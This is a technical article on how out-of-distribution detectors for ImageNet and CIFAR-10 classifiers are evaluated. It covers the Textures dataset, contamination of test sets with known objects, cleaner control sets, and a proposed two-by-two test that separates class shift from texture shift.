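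The labels are adjectives, so "veined" covers both leaves and marble. A piece of marble may also be veined, stratified and cracked at once, so workers checked each picture for the other labels most likely to apply. *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation* (2015), a later account of the dataset, explains that the texture had to fill the frame so that a program could study the pattern without first having to find it. This matters for OOD tests because a photograph with no background and no central object looks unlike most of ImageNet, whatever it shows.

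### From description to detection

By 2021, Textures had become a standard source of "unknown" images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) follows a protocol from a 2021 paper by Huang and Li, which tests ImageNet-1K models on four collections: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and Textures. Textures is also common in tests of models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as frog, horse and truck. Wang and colleagues list it among six common out-of-distribution datasets for those models, along with pictures of house numbers and several collections of scenes.

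The procedure is nearly the same everywhere:

1. Train a classifier on the ID classes, or download one.
2. Choose a scoring rule and fix its settings without using any Textures images.
3. Score the ID test images. For ImageNet-1K these are usually the validation images.
4. Resize the Textures photographs to the network's input size and score them in the same way, ignoring their 47 labels.
5. Compute the AUROC over all pairs of one ID image and one Textures image. With ImageNet-1K there are 282 million pairs.
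6. Compute the FPR at 95% TPR.
7. Do the same with the other OOD datasets and average the results.

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so the resizing in step 4 shrinks a Textures photograph by a factor of about 9 to 20, which must erase much of its finer pattern. A CIFAR-10 score and an ImageNet score on "Textures" therefore come from rather different pictures.

Nobody has to look at the pictures at any point in this procedure.

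### Scores computed from the outputs

Just before its last layer, a classifier has reduced the image to a list of numbers called the feature vector, h. For each class k, the last layer multiplies h by a set of weights w_k and adds a constant b_k:

ℓ_k = w_k · h + b_k

The result ℓ_k is the logit for that class. In this notation, the softmax probabilities are p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j). Three widely used scores need only these outputs:

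- Maximum softmax probability: S(x) = max_k p_k
- Maximum logit: S(x) = max_k ℓ_k
- Energy: S(x) = log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

(Many papers define energy as the negative of this last quantity, but the detector is the same.)

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image the logits 10, 6 and 6 and another image 5, 1 and 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the top probability is 96.5% for both. The maximum logits are 10 and 5, and the energy scores are 10.04 and 5.04, so the second image looks much less familiar by either score. Wang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter feature vectors than ID images. They suggest that maximum logit and energy do well because both are sensitive to this length.

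### Scores computed from the features

Other scores compare h itself with the feature vectors of the training images. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the nearest class average:

S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how much the features vary within a class. Σ gives a difference more weight when it is large relative to the usual variation within a class. For example, if the features are uncorrelated, a difference of 10 in one feature adds 1 to the squared distance when that feature's standard deviation within a class is 10, and 100 when it is 1.

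The nearest-neighbour score, or KNN, uses individual training images instead of class averages:

S(x) = −‖h − h_(k)‖

where h_(k) is the k-th closest training vector, usually after scaling every vector to length 1. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the outputs with the features:

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k) − α‖r‖

The first term is the energy score. The vector r is the part of h that lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary, and the constant α scales the length of r to match the logits. If the training features lay close to a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, the length of r would be the distance from the sheet to an image's features. Bitterwolf and colleagues class ViM as feature-based because it uses more than the logits.

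### What the scores achieve on Textures

Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested many of these rules on two ImageNet-1K classifiers, the convolutional network BiT and a vision transformer (ViT). These are the results on Textures, in percent:

| Score | BiT, AUROC | BiT, FPR | ViT, AUROC | ViT, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8 | 77.2 | 87.1 | 48.5 |
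| Maximum logit | 81.7 | 73.6 | 93.1 | 30.3 |
| Energy | 81.1 | 73.9 | 93.4 | 28.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.3 | 14.0 | 94.2 | 25.3 |
| ViM | 98.9 | 4.6 | 95.3 | 20.1 |

On BiT, the best feature-based score beats the best output-based one by 17 points of AUROC, but on the transformer the gap is only 2 points.

Mahalanobis's advantage on BiT is also limited to Textures, so the choice of test dataset can change which method looks better. It beats maximum softmax probability by nearly 18 points on Textures but does worse on the other three: 85.8% against 87.9% on iNaturalist, 78.1% against 81.8% on SUN and 73.1% against 79.3% on Places.

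For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues compared output-based scores on a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, that they trained in several ways. These are three of them, again with AUROC on Textures:

| Training | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Mixup | 81.5 | 79.6 | 76.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. Outlier exposure adds pictures from outside the ten classes and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for these pictures. Changing the training method moves the AUROC by up to 22 points, while changing the score hardly affects it under ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the success of outlier exposure to the similarity in feature space between its extra pictures and the OOD test images.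 If so, the 98.8% partly reflects that similarity.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It needs no classifier layer because it can compare an image with a phrase for each ImageNet class, such as "a photo of a teapot". A softmax over these similarities gives a score much like maximum softmax probability. With the final layer alone, the AUROC on Textures was 86.2%. Averaging the scores from several layers, including intermediate ones, raised it to 94.8% and cut the FPR from 57.3% to 25.5%. This averaging added less than 3 points of AUROC on iNaturalist and on Places, and it lowered the AUROC on SUN from 92.6% to 89.7%.

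The advantage of feature-based detectors can also become a large disadvantage when images are damaged. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of severe damage, such as noise and blur, to both ImageNet and Textures images. Energy still reached an AUROC of 78.2% and maximum softmax probability 72.9%, but KNN fell to 50.4%, ViM to 29.3% and a single-layer version of Mahalanobis to 26.4%. The scores for ViM and Mahalanobis are so far below 50% that these detectors usually rated a damaged ImageNet image as more likely to be OOD than a damaged texture. On undamaged images, ViM had averaged 87.6% over five OOD datasets, slightly better than maximum softmax probability. Lee and colleagues suggest that statistics collected from clean training images no longer fit once the test images are damaged.

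Their own method reached 99.4% on the damaged Textures images, but it solves an easier problem. It receives images in batches, half of them OOD, and keeps a running average of the features of those it classifies as unknown, so it learns during the test what the unknown images look like. When they mixed all five OOD datasets in one stream, so that the unknown images had less in common, its AUROC was only 68.1%.

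### Why features might help here

Rakotoarivony's explanation is that output-based scores work well for detecting images near the boundary between two classes but are overconfident about images far from all the training data, while distance-based scores have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The formulas make this plausible. A logit keeps growing as h moves in the direction of w_k, even far from all training images, so a very unusual image can still get a large logit. The distance to the nearest class average, by contrast, eventually grows as h moves in any direction.

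The size of the feature vector may also matter. BiT's has 2,048 entries and there are 1,000 logits, so h can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. If a texture photograph differs from the training images mainly in those directions, the output-based scores cannot detect the difference, but Mahalanobis and ViM can. The transformer's feature vector has 768 entries, fewer than the number of classes, so it may have no such directions. This could be one reason for the transformer's smaller gap, although the two networks differ in many other ways.

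The CLIP result is consistent with an explanation less favorable to the detector. Lee and colleagues note that early layers capture local patterns such as textures and edges, while later layers capture the meaning of the image. If adding earlier layers helps mainly on Textures, the detector may be responding more to surface appearance than to the absence of a known object.

### Two changes at once

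Like the scenes from Places, a typical Textures photograph differs from ImageNet images in both class and appearance. It shows something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and it is a close-up with no background or main object.

Suppose a detector flags a picture only when its left and right halves have the same statistics. It would flag most of Textures and accept most of ImageNet, so its AUROC could be high even though it uses no information about which classes the model has learned. It would accept a tapir in a field, although ImageNet has no tapir class, and flag a close-up of velvet, which is an ImageNet class. A high AUROC on Textures is therefore not enough to show that a detector can recognize new classes.

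Papers disagree about what kind of test Textures is. Lee and colleagues use it as an example of semantic shift. Rakotoarivony calls it "far-OOD", meaning that its images are very different from the training data, but the term doesn't specify how they differ. Yang and colleagues list it under the heading "Unnecessary Covariate Shifts" and object that its domain is too specific to have the variety of classes found in the real world. Wang and colleagues, who use Textures as one of their test sets for OOD detection, describe OOD detection in general as the detection of covariate shift, but they also say that the classes of Textures and CIFAR-10 are "mutually exclusive".

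Each label is partly right. "Semantic shift" is correct for most of the pictures under the definition used here, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that the detector responded to the class.

### Zebras among the stripes

Some images in Textures show objects from ImageNet-1K classes, so it is wrong to label them as unknown. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from the dataset and found such objects in 25.6% of them, leaving out the few unclear cases. Some of these were striped pictures that showed zebras.

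Earlier researchers had noticed part of the problem and removed four patterns whose names match ImageNet classes: bubbly (bubble), honeycombed (honeycomb), cobwebbed (spider web) and spiralled (spiral). Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected this reduced version and still found a known object in 20.0% of the images. Scaled up, that is about 1,030 of the remaining 5,160 photographs, compared with about 1,440 of the original 5,640. Over two thirds of the contaminated images therefore seem to belong to patterns whose names don't match an ImageNet class.

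Far fewer of the photographs in Textures can show a CIFAR-10 class, because CIFAR-10 has only ten. But the claim that the two datasets' classes do not overlap is little evidence of what the photographs show, because the Textures classes are named with adjectives and the CIFAR-10 classes are animals and vehicles.

### The score of a perfect detector

ID contamination puts a limit on what a good detector should score. Let c be the share of test images that show a known object. The AUROC on the whole set is then a weighted average:

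A = (1 − c) · A_new + c · A_known

A_new is the probability that an ordinary ID image scores higher than a Textures image that doesn't show a known object. A_known is the same probability for a Textures image that shows a known object.

A perfect detector would always rank the new things below the ID images, so A_new would be 100%. If it also recognised the zebras and scored them like other ID images, A_known would be 50%. With c at 25.6%, the AUROC would be 74.4% + 12.8%, or about 87%. At the usual threshold, 95% of the known objects would pass, so the FPR would be 0.95 × 25.6%, or about 24%.

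Many published detectors do better than this. To see what that implies, solve the formula for A_known and give the detector full credit on everything else:

A_known ≥ (A − (1 − c)) / c

A detector with a reported AUROC of 95% must therefore rank Textures images of known objects below ordinary ID images at least (95 − 74.4) / 25.6, or about 80%, of the time. The percentage is higher if the detector misranks any Textures images of unknown classes.

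The limits depend on which version of the dataset a paper used:

| | All 47 patterns | Four patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Images showing a known object | 25.6% | 20.0% |
| AUROC of the perfect detector | 87% | 90% |
| FPR of the perfect detector | 24% | 19% |
| Minimum A_known if AUROC is 95% | 80% | 75% |
| Minimum A_known if AUROC is 98.9% | 96% | 95% |

The last row is for ViM on BiT, whose FPR leads to a similar conclusion. ViM accepted only 4.6% of the Textures images. Even if all of these showed known objects, it accepted at most 23% of the Textures images with known objects on either version, compared with 95% of ordinary ID images.

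The ceilings of 87% and 24% depend on the assumption that images of known objects score like ordinary ID images. This is generous, because the object may be in the background or the picture may show only a zebra's flank. The minimum values of A_known do not depend on this assumption, but they are valid only if the inspectors' judgements are correct and their sample represents the whole dataset.

With 400 images, the margin of error on the 25.6% contamination estimate is about 4 points either way. Over that range, the perfect detector's AUROC lies between 85% and 89%, its FPR between 20% and 28%, and the minimum A_known for a reported AUROC of 95% between 77% and 83%. The unclear images matter less, because they made up at most 6.7% of any sample the team inspected. Counting them all as new would lower the contamination to 23.9% at the lowest.

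A_known may be this high because the detector missed the zebra altogether, or because a zebra's flank filling the frame looks unlike the zebras in the training set and so lowered the detector's score. In either case the detector flagged a known class as unknown, and the test counts this mistake as a success. A better model that recognises the zebra and accepts it gets a higher FPR, which counts against it. Once a detector is above the ceiling, a further gain on Textures may only mean that it rejects known objects more consistently.

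Contamination can also distort comparisons between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed known objects from four contaminated test sets, the FPR of a vision transformer fell with both maximum softmax probability and Mahalanobis, but more with Mahalanobis. The size of the distortion therefore depends on which score the detector uses, so subtracting the same number from every result would not correct it.

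### Choosing and reporting texture images

The easiest remedy is to use images that someone has already checked. Bitterwolf and colleagues published the 2,715 images left after they cleaned samples from eleven test sets, and they recommend reporting results on these alongside those on the originals. Roughly 300 of the images probably come from Textures. That is enough to detect a large effect of contamination, but an FPR of 20% measured on 300 images has a margin of error of 4 or 5 percentage points.

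Cleaning the whole dataset would take one person about 16 hours at ten seconds an image. The difficulty is remembering 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues dealt with this in their own test set, NINCO, by showing a classifier's top five predictions beside each image. Removing the four overlapping patterns is quicker but leaves most of the contamination in place. Either way, a paper should state how many patterns it used, since the AUROC ceiling differs by about 3 points between the two versions.

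Results for each pattern are more informative than a single average. Bitterwolf and colleagues advise reporting the distribution of results over OOD classes and the result for each class, which for Textures would mean 47 FPRs. If a detector accepts many striped images and few others, the next step is to look at the striped images it accepted. With 120 images per pattern, an FPR of 20% is uncertain by about 7 points, so only large differences between patterns are worth investigating. *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020) provides 24,697 short descriptions by online workers, covering 5,369 of the images. A tester could use these to group the images by something other than their main adjective.

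Cimpoi and colleagues mention other texture datasets that sort their pictures by material, including CUReT, KTH-TIPS and the Flickr Material Dataset. CUReT and KTH-TIPS vary the lighting and viewpoint systematically, so it should be easier to find out what each picture shows. But a material can also overlap with an ImageNet class. For example, KTH-TIPS includes bread, and ImageNet has a class for French loaves.

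Generated textures can avoid accidentally including known objects, such as zebras, if the source image does not contain them. Gram-matrix synthesis from a photograph of a zebra would produce zebra stripes, and a tester could not easily decide whether those still count as a known object. Patterns computed from a formula, such as random noise or plain colours, do not have this problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues include such images in a set of 17 "unit tests", each with 400 simple synthetic images that any good detector should flag as unknown. They suggest counting a test as failed when the detector accepts more than 10% of its images as known, and reporting the number of failed tests separately so that a good average cannot hide them.

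Some of the scores that do best on Textures fail these tests. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis and ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while maximum softmax probability rejected them all. A plain grey image is the simplest possible texture because its statistics are the same everywhere. On a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, Mahalanobis rejected all three kinds, so the failure depends on both the score and the network, and each combination has to be checked. Patterns generated from formulas look even less like photographs than Textures does, so they are useful for finding such failures but cannot show whether a detector recognises a new class.

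## Building comparison images in which only the class changes

A typical Textures photograph differs from ImageNet-1K images in both class and appearance, so a tester needs a control set to find out which difference a detector responds to. This set should contain new classes photographed in the same way as the training images. For the ten-animal classifier, it could be ordinary pictures of tapirs in fields. If a detector flags most of the textures but few of the tapirs, it is probably responding more to appearance than to class.

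Images in the control set must show no known objects but otherwise resemble the training set. Meeting both requirements is hard because the most similar photographs come from ImageNet's own archive, where many supposedly new classes overlap with known ones.

### From ImageNet-21K to ImageNet-OOD

The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K come from the about 21,000 in ImageNet-21K. Each class is an entry in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, with "microwave" under "kitchen appliance". The images in both collections were gathered in the same way, by searching the web for the class name and having people check the results. Yang and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-OOD from the unused part of ImageNet-21K, starting from a tidied version with about 11,000 classes.

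The first step was to remove the 1,000 known classes and all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet. "Frozen dessert", for example, had to be removed because it is an ancestor of "ice cream" and so includes pictures of it.

Next they removed everything under "organism", because WordNet sorts living things both by biological group and by everyday category and lacks many of the links between the two. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet does not place it above "cattle", so the first step would have missed it. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same problem with "police dog", which mostly shows German shepherds but is neither an ancestor nor a descendant of any other dog class.

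The third step accounts for the possibility that the dog-versus-vehicle classifier learned "animal" versus "vehicle". Yang and colleagues found the common ancestor of every pair of known classes and moved each class up to one level below such an ancestor. "Dog" would then become something like "animal", so a cat would no longer count as new. ImageNet-1K has many closely related classes, so the resulting categories are usually much narrower. For example, it includes both "toaster" and "microwave", so a model has to distinguish between kitchen appliances. A food processor can therefore count as new, and the final set includes it.

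In the last step, the researchers inspected classes by hand. The first two steps had left 5,074 classes, and comparing each with all 1,000 known classes would have taken about five million comparisons, so they compared only "sister" classes, which share a direct parent with a known class. This left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs. They rejected pairs that people cannot reliably tell apart, such as the viola and the violin, and selected 1,000 classes. The third step comes before this selection in the paper's main text but after it in the appendix. They then examined the 1,000 images whose features were closest to those of ImageNet-1K's validation images. They found classes that look like a known class but are far from it in WordNet. For example, nearly all pictures of "aqualung" show a scuba diver, which is a known class.

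The result is 31,807 images in 637 classes, including anvils, chandeliers and omelettes. The selection took 20 hours and the final review six.

The short checking time suggests that some known objects remain. Six hours for 31,807 images is 0.7 seconds each, too little to check a picture for 1,000 kinds of object, and the detailed account describes closely examining only the 1,000 nearest images. An omelette on a plate would probably fail Bitterwolf and colleagues' rule, which counts a plate beside a table knife as a known object.

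The published list of classes also includes nine human occupations, such as astronaut and nurse, although WordNet places people under "organism". The list's dozen or so fabrics, such as tweed, lace and silk, matter more for a texture test because a close-up of tweed is itself a texture. A tester who wants a control without textures should leave the fabric classes out.

Some evidence suggests that ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-1K are well matched in appearance. Yang and colleagues applied detectors to networks with random weights, which have not been trained to recognize classes. The scores separated ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-1K no better than chance, although they did separate blurred images. But random networks may not pick up differences that a trained network would use.

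### NINCO: fewer images, each one checked

Bitterwolf and colleagues prioritized clean labels in NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They chose candidate classes for variety and difficulty, and used WordNet's definitions, species records and Wikipedia to decide whether each was outside ImageNet's classes. The northern elephant seal qualified partly because it lacks external ears, unlike the sea lion, which is an ImageNet class.

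They then looked at every image themselves instead of paying online workers. They removed a picture if any part of a known object was visible, if they could not decide, or if the new object was missing, as in pictures of animal tracks.

Only one of NINCO's 64 classes comes from ImageNet-21K. Another 35 come from Species, a collection of wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist, and the rest come from sets of food, scenes and household objects, or directly from the web. A naturalist's photograph of a spider may differ from an ImageNet photograph in framing, lighting or resolution, and Yang and colleagues warn that detectors could exploit such differences. But NINCO includes many of the animals that ImageNet-OOD leaves out.

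### The Semantic Shift Benchmark: classes chosen by distance

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, wanted to control how different the new classes are. Their Semantic Shift Benchmark also uses the tidied ImageNet-21K. For each candidate class u, they counted the steps in WordNet to every known class c and added them up:

D(u) = Σ_c d(u, c)

They sorted the candidate classes by this total and took 1,000 with large totals as an "easy" set and 1,000 with small totals as a "hard" set. Each set has 50,000 images.

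The sum of a candidate class's distances to all 1,000 known classes is a poor guide to its distance from the nearest one. Suppose one candidate is one step from a known class and 16 steps from each of the other 999, for a total of 15,985. Another is eight steps from each of the 1,000, for a total of 8,000. By this measure, the first candidate is easier to recognise as new, even though it is almost identical to a known class.

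The benchmark also has sets of birds, cars and aircraft, where this problem does not arise. For birds, Vaze and colleagues used a dataset with labels for 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They trained a classifier on 100 species and divided the other 100 into easy, medium and hard groups by how closely their attributes resembled those of any training species. Known and new birds come from the same dataset, so their photographs should be well matched. However, this method requires a specially trained classifier, and Vaze and colleagues could not even start from an ImageNet model because ImageNet includes some of the same birds.

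### Known objects in supposedly new classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several test sets. The last column shows the results of applying the earlier calculation for Textures to these sets.

| Test set | Images showing a known object | AUROC of the perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% | 73% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% | 79% |
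| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 90% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 98% |

Some of this contamination is categorical, meaning that the new class overlaps with a known one. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has "hay", and the Semantic Shift Benchmark treats the rainbow lorikeet as new although "lorikeet" is a known class. The rest is incidental, as when a photograph from a class that doesn't overlap has a known object in the background.

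Oddly, the easy half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark is more contaminated than the hard half, and the difference is too large to be chance in samples of this size. The summed distance may partly explain this, because a close relative of one known class can enter the easy set if most other known classes are far away.

ImageNet-O has a different weakness. To make the set difficult, its makers selected ImageNet-21K images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class. The model may be confident because the image does show that class, so this method favours contaminated images unless someone removes them afterwards.

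OpenImage-O is much cleaner because human labellers checked its images. But its photographs come from outside ImageNet, and Yang and colleagues noticed that many look different from ImageNet's.

Contamination can account for most of a detector's apparent errors. On the full Species collection, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector was marked wrong for accepting showed a known object. *COSTARR* (2025), which introduces a detection method, excludes sets with more than 20% contamination from its main results. It also reports finding known objects among the Places images on which two detectors disagreed. Other papers still use such sets. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests on the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, NINCO and Textures, and classes all three as semantic shift.

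### Clean labels or matched appearance

Known objects in a test set make a good detector look worse, while a difference in appearance usually makes a detector look better. A set with both faults may give a believable score only because the errors partly cancel.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tried to avoid both by looking for new classes inside ImageNet-1K's own validation set. They point out that the images in NINCO and ImageNet-OOD did not go through ImageNet-1K's selection process, so they may still look somewhat different. A recent relabelling of the 50,000 validation images had left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 labels. One of these, originally labelled "electric ray", shows a fish called a Denison barb.

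Two annotators examined each of these images using a language model's description, a reverse image search and a list of similar known classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They accepted 655 images, covering 522 new classes. Another 962 showed a known class, and 980 remained undecided. Of the 474 images that the earlier relabelling had declared outside the 1,000 classes, 42% showed one of them, so even trained people working carefully make many mistakes of this kind.

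The appearance of these 655 images is about as well matched as it can be, but the selection is unusual because someone once accepted every image as an example of a known class, and 55% show a close relative of that class, such as another breed or species. Detectors do far worse here than on NINCO or ImageNet-OOD. The better-matched appearance may explain some of that gap, but the classes are also harder to tell apart, and there is no way to separate the two effects using this set.

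ImageNet-OOD without its fabrics seems to be the best main control for a texture test. It is large, and its pictures come from nearly the same process as the training images. A tester could inspect a few hundred of them at random to estimate how many show known objects. NINCO is a good second control because it has a different main weakness. If a detector flags textures much more often than it flags images from either set, neither leftover known objects nor wildlife photography is likely to fully explain the difference.

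### Grading both shifts instead of sorting images

So far, each image has been treated as either known or new. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare this to asking how many grains can be taken from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They prefer to measure separately how much an image differs from the training set in class and in appearance.

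Their method, LAID (Language Aligned Image feature Decomposition), uses CLIP, which maps an image and its matching text to similar feature vectors. LAID has four steps.

1. Multiply a CLIP feature vector f, of length l, by an l × l matrix W. The matrix is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects the vector without losing any information.
2. Treat the first half of the result, f_sem, as class and the second half, f_cov, as appearance.
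3. Train W on short texts, so that changing the class mainly affects the first half and changing the style mainly affects the second.
4. Apply the same W to images, relying on CLIP's alignment of images with text.

Each training example in step 3 has three texts. The standard text might be "a sketch of a horse", the class-changed text "a sketch of a teapot", and the style-changed text "a blurry photo of a horse". Writing T for the features of the standard text, T^class for those of the class-changed text and T^style for those of the style-changed text, training reduces

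L_sem = dist(T_sem, T^style_sem) − dist(T_sem, T^class_sem) + α

L_cov = dist(T_cov, T^class_cov) − dist(T_cov, T^style_cov) + α

where dist is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and α is a fixed margin. The first formula pulls the two horses together in the class half and pushes the teapot away. The second pulls the two sketches together in the appearance half and pushes the blurry photo away. A third term, ‖WᵀW − I‖², keeps W close to orthogonal.

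The degree of class shift is then the distance from a test image to the nearest ImageNet-1K image in the class half:

D_sem(x) = min_z dist(x_sem, z_sem)

Here z ranges over the ImageNet-1K images. The appearance shift D_cov is the same distance in the other half. In practice the researchers use the tenth-nearest image, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd neighbour. They divide each scale into eight levels and sort about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into the 64 combinations, which make up their benchmark, IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD).

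Long and colleagues checked the split by using each half alone to classify ImageNet-1K images. CLIP's full features gave 70.1% accuracy, the class half 67.5% and the appearance half 7.3%. The class half therefore keeps almost all the class information. The appearance half still has some, since random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. This check does not test how well the appearance half captures appearance.

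The grid is also very uneven. The fullest cell has about 840,000 images, while the cell with the lowest class shift and the highest appearance shift, which best matches a brick horse, has none. Of the images with the highest appearance shift, 88% also have the highest class shift. Real photographs of familiar things in very unfamiliar styles are rare, at least in ImageNet-21K.

To fill the gaps, the researchers made Syn-IS (Synthetic Incremental Shift), a set of generated images. They paired ImageNet-21K labels with 51 styles, such as pixel art and stained glass, and used an image generator to make 5,000 images for each subset. They graded the prompts rather than the finished images, so an image that does not follow its prompt ends up in the wrong cell. Generated images may also share traces that a detector can pick up at any level of shift.

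### What LAID can miss

LAID can only measure what CLIP's features contain. Long and colleagues found that two detectors barely responded to the class shift and suggested that these detectors may use low-level features that CLIP's encoders do not extract. If fine texture is among the missing features, changing it would barely affect either score. They also acknowledge that CLIP aligns text and images imperfectly, so a matrix trained on text may not divide image features quite the same way.

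The training texts describe the style of a whole picture more than the surface of an object. The class words come from ImageNet-21K, whose labels include tweed and silk. An image of a horse covered in tweed could therefore also move in the class half, and LAID would measure a change of class where a person sees only a change of texture.

Another problem with the formula is that it looks for the nearest neighbours in each half separately. The brick horse might be close to ordinary horses in the class half and to ImageNet-1K's stone walls in the appearance half. Both shifts would then be small, even though no training image combines a horse with such a surface. LAID is more useful for spotting large differences in style between test sets than for confirming whether texture has changed. It is also a poor choice for testing CLIP itself, because CLIP would be used to measure the shifts in its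 own test images.

### A two-by-two test

A simpler approach is to vary class and texture in one experiment, so that every combination occurs. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) used this design with DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles. It split the classes into groups A and B, used photographs of A as the known images, and tested on photographs of B, sketches of A and sketches of B. Photographs of new classes were the hardest to detect, and sketches of new classes were the easiest. But a sketch changes colour and contour as well as texture, and the experiment counted sketches of known classes as images that should be flagged.

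*Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) objects that the distinction between class and style depends only on the application. For a program that sorts cloth by pattern, stripes are the class. The tester therefore has to choose the classes before making any images.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test new classes, and altered or redrawn images of known classes to test changes in appearance. These sets do not include images of new classes with the same changes in appearance, which are needed to see how the two shifts combine.

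A two-by-two texture test could use ImageNet-1K validation images for the known classes and ImageNet-OOD images, excluding fabrics, for the new ones. The tester would stylize both sets with the same random choice of textures at the same strength. The unstylized images should also pass through the decoder, with the stylization coefficient set to 0, so that its blur affects all four groups. The tester should leave out classes such as honeycomb, and people should check that the stylized objects are still recognisable.

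Here are invented results for one detector, showing the share of images it flags:

| | Original texture | Changed texture |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | 5% | 40% |
| New class | 20% | 60% |

The 5% follows from the usual threshold. From there to the bottom right corner, the share rises by 55 percentage points, which can be divided as follows:

- Texture alone: 40 − 5 = 35 points
- Class alone: 20 − 5 = 15 points
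- Interaction: 60 − 40 − 20 + 5 = 5 points

Texture accounts for 64% of the rise, class for 27%, and their interaction, which neither change produces by itself, for 9%. Without the interaction, the last cell would be 5 + 35 + 15 = 55%, not 60%.

If a test used only unchanged images of known classes and stylized images of new ones, the detector would appear to flag 60% of images from new classes with a 5% false alarm rate. Testing the other two combinations shows that it flags only 20% of new objects with ordinary surfaces, but 40% of familiar objects whose texture has changed. It is therefore twice as likely to reject a horse with a brick texture as an ordinary tapir, although it should accept the horse as a known class and reject the tapir as a new one.

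The interaction needs more caution than the other two figures. With 1,000 separate images in each cell, its margin of error is about 5 points, so the true interaction could easily be zero. Stylizing the same photographs that appear in the left column would usually reduce the error. The interaction's sign also depends on the scale. In percentage points, texture has a larger effect on new classes than on known ones, 40 against 35. In odds (flagged images divided by accepted images), the effect is larger for known classes, where changing the texture multiplies the odds by about 12.7, compared with only 6 for new ones.

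The 35 and 15 points also depend on the images. Weaker stylization would lower the first figure, and new classes closer to the known ones, such as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, would probably lower the second. The second figure would also include the effect of any remaining difference between ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-1K photographs other than class. A change in texture, such as an added brick pattern, and a change in class, such as a tapir, can't be measured on a common scale, so the result applies only to these textures and classes. A careful tester would repeat the comparison with several strengths of stylization and more than one set of new classes.

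## What out-of-distribution detectors respond to

Published experiments cover parts of such a two-by-two table, mostly using sketches, artworks or damaged photographs instead of changed textures. Their results appear to conflict. In one study, detectors flag familiar objects in an unusual style before they flag new objects. In another, they respond strongly to new classes and only weakly to style.

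### Sketches of known classes against photographs of new ones

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K and averaged the results over the networks. They took images of new classes from ImageNet-OOD and images of known classes from either the ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs or one of three altered sets. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes, ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, such as paintings, toys and tattoos, and ImageNet-C has photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects. In all four cases, a good new-class detector should score the known classes higher than the new ones.

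Three of the nine detectors are new to this report. Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's feature vector and the class weights. ASH-B removes a large part of the network's late activations before computing a score, and ReAct caps the unusually large ones. The figures are AUROCs in percent, always against ImageNet-OOD:

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Sketches | Renditions | Damaged photographs |
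|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8 | 46.4 | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 41.0 | 40.4 | 52.3 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 39.9 | 38.9 | 51.5 |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7 | 38.0 | 36.3 | 55.4 |
| ASH-B | 79.5 | 41.8 | 46.2 | 51.5 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 31.8 | 35.9 | 46.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 43.6 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 36.9 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| KNN | 59.3 | 26.3 | 36.9 | 39.7 |

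With ordinary photographs, the best detector beats the softmax baseline by only 0.9 points. The newer methods have a larger advantage on OpenImage-O, where ASH-B reaches 90.1% and the baseline 84.6%, but many OpenImage-O pictures differ from ImageNet's in appearance as well as class. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B is slightly worse than the baseline.

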